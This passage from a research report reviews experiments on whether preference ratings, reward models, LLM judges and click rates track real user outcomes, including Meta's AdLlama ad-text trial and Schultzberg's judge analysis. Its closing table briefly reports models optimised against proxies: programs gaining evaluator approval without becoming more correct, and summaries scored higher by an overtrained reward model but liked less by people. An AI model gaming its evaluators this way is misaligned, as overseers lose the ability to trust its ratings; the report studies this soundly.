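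Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. This time 62% preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Asking people to study and grade a summary may also change their preferences, because grading takes more attention than using the summary to choose a kettle.

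Asking people to think aloud can change the result. When 11 people did the original task this way, eight preferred the similar meals. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. A trial should therefore ask for comments and ratings only after participants have made their decisions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the percentage who found the right ingredient.

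| Help from the AI | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with a prompt to think | 57% | 27% |

People who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did significantly worse on questions where the AI was wrong. This is partly expected, because people who trust advice tend to follow it when it is bad. But people who liked the system more also did worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right. The average ratings of the two kinds of assistance didn't differ significantly, so the evidence is a correlation among participants rather than a clear preference for the worse design.

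Averaged over all questions, the AI looked beneficial. Only the comparison with unaided people on the misleading questions showed how much harm it did there. A trial of summaries should therefore include an unaided group, and the developer should report results separately for products where the summary misleads readers.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, repeated the comparison with text from language models. They gave 126 people step-by-step plans for answering maths and trivia questions with a calculator or web search. Each person first saw two plans and said which would help more, then received one of the two at random. Preference therefore didn't affect which plan people used, which allowed a fair comparison between preference and results. The researchers measured how much each plan helped by combining accuracy and speed across 4,388 attempts.

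People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six reward models did no better, and neither did GPT-4o, whether it judged the plans or simulated a user carrying them out. Short plans that repeated the question's wording were popular, but these features didn't predict whether a plan helped.

There were only about seven attempts per plan, so the measure of which plan helped more is noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have scored well below 100%. This noise has less effect on a second result, which is that people did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had preferred. The gap therefore didn't arise simply because different plans suit different people.

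A summariser trained on predicted preference could score well in a rating study while its readers made no better decisions than before. These experiments don't show that ratings are always misleading, however, and the last two tasks involved explanations and plans, not summaries.

### A reward that changed real clicks

The largest field test of a reward learned from past behaviour comes from advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama, a model that writes several variations of an advertiser's text. Meta, Facebook's owner, already had records of ads that had run with several texts but the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the winner.

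A Bradley–Terry reward model learned from the pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then trained against it with a KL penalty and a charge for length. The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. (They call their method RLPF, for performance feedback, but it isn't the RLPF that summarises people's histories.)

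For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1%). The p-value was 0.03, and the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

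Some of the effect may come from advertisers writing more texts rather than better ones. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations (19.9 on average against 16.8), and Meta's system shows users the variations that perform best. With more texts to choose from, the system could find a better one even if the average text were no better. The experiment measured the overall effect of giving advertisers the tool, which combines any effects of better writing and more variations.

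Meta also has an interest in the result because it sells the advertising, and everyone who wrote the paper works or used to work there. The randomised design protects against many errors, but only Meta could repeat the experiment on its own platform.

Clicks leave out most of what matters to a reader. Jiang and colleagues treat the click-through rate as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to measure reliably. They don't report whether the texts were accurate or whether people were glad they had clicked. AdLlama had what this report calls a persuasion reward. The trial shows that training on past behaviour can move later behaviour in the rewarded direction, as El and Zou's smaller test of sales pitches also suggested, but it doesn't show that readers were better off.

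Another field test measured something closer to a benefit for users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members of a streaming service. One group saw explanations of why the service recommended a title, written by a system tuned to a model judge that agreed well with people. Compared with a group that saw no explanations, this group had 0.3% more sessions in which people found something to play and 0.2% more viewing of unfamiliar titles. The paper calls agreement between the judge and people "necessary" but not "sufficient" for such gains. No group saw explanations from an untuned system, so the experiment can't show how much the judge contributed.

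### Offline scores and online effects

Companies would like to skip these experiments and release a change whenever a judge's score improves. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that the usual evidence, a judge's agreement with people about which texts are good, doesn't justify this. Such agreement doesn't show whether a change that raises the judge's score also improves what users do. A company can find this out only by comparing the effects on the score and on user behaviour across many past changes.

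Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, had GPT-4o-mini rate the headlines in 183 Upworthy pairs. It rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. He then compared the difference in rating within each pair with the difference in click rate.

Noise in either measure can hide a real relationship. If R² is the share of variation in the true click effects that the true rating effects explain, the observed share will be about

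$$R^2_{\text{observed}}\approx\kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2$$

where κ_S and κ_Y are the shares of variation in the measured ratings and click effects that are real and not sampling noise. Here they were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise would have hidden only about a third of the relationship. After correcting for it, Schultzberg still found an R² of just 0.023. At an accepted risk of 10% that a change does no good or does harm, his rule would release a headline without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

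The result is less surprising given that the judge was asked about clarity. A headline can attract clicks by withholding information, so the clearer headline may get fewer clicks. The archive doesn't explain the result, since Jung and An predicted 86.5% of its winners with a model fine-tuned on clicks. Schultzberg notes that a judge asked about engagement might do better.

A judge can also mislead if its accuracy changes between the old texts and the new ones. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. A new system raises the share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 points worse at recognising good answers from that system. The measured change is then

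$$0.85\times 2.0-0.65\times 3.0=-0.25\text{ points}$$

The improvement looks like a slight decline, and testing more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. Training a summariser against a judge could cause the opposite error, making the summariser look better than it is.

Other companies report mixed results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found that simulated rejections of code suggestions correlated with real dismissals in two groups of live experiments (0.38 and 0.62). But it describes the links between its offline and online measures as too weak to establish that one predicts the other. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed business strategies correlated with live test results at 0.67. The model scored strategies, not texts, but the result shows that the relationship isn't always weak.

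Even if high scores lead to good results at first, this needs checking after release. A company that tests only the changes with uncertain scores stops learning whether high scores still lead to good results. Schultzberg recommends also sending a random share of high-scoring changes to live experiments. For a summariser, the developer could keep showing some readers the untrained policy's summaries and compare their return rates with everyone else's.

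### When proxies have tracked real outcomes

The table covers only experiments that compared a proxy with people's choices or results. Jung and An, Schultzberg, Buçinca and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues tested proxies on texts or designs that nobody had optimised against them. In the other rows, a policy or selection method had already optimised the proxy, which is a harder test.

| Condition | Did the proxy track the outcome? | What happened | Experiment |
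|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to clicks on different texts for the same ad | Yes, for clicks | Click-through rate rose by 6.7% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Predictor fitted to people's decisions on the same task | Yes | Readers were right 63.7% of the time, against 55.1% with synthetic decisions | Shu and colleagues |
| Simulated customers choosing between sales pitches | Yes, for preference | The trained pitch won 55.9% of simulated choices and 56.2% of human ones | El and Zou |
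| Simulated ratings given after the outcome was known | Yes | Average utility was 0.43, against −0.16 with immediate ratings | Liang and colleagues |
| Sentences chosen to preserve a trained model's prediction | Yes | Only this method's readers beat chance | Hsu and Tan |
| Model fine-tuned on clicks and tested on later headlines from the same site | Yes, for clicks | It picked 86.5% of winners | Jung and An |
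| Judge asked about clarity when the outcome was clicks | No | Ratings explained about 2% of the variation in click effects | Schultzberg |
| Preference between explanations when the AI was wrong | No | People were right 48% of the time with the preferred kind and 63% with the other | Buçinca and colleagues, 2020 |
| Trust in an AI when its advice was wrong | No | People with more trust did worse | Buçinca and colleagues, 2021 |
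| Preferences, reward models and a simulated user choosing between plans | Barely | They picked the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time | Balepur and colleagues |
| Ratings given before the outcome was known | No | First ratings were almost equal, but one chatbot's customers did far worse | Liang and colleagues |
| Approval by evaluators with limited time | No | Approval of programs rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed | Wen and colleagues |
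| Reward model after heavy training against it | No | Labellers liked the summaries less as the predicted quality rose | Stiennon and colleagues |
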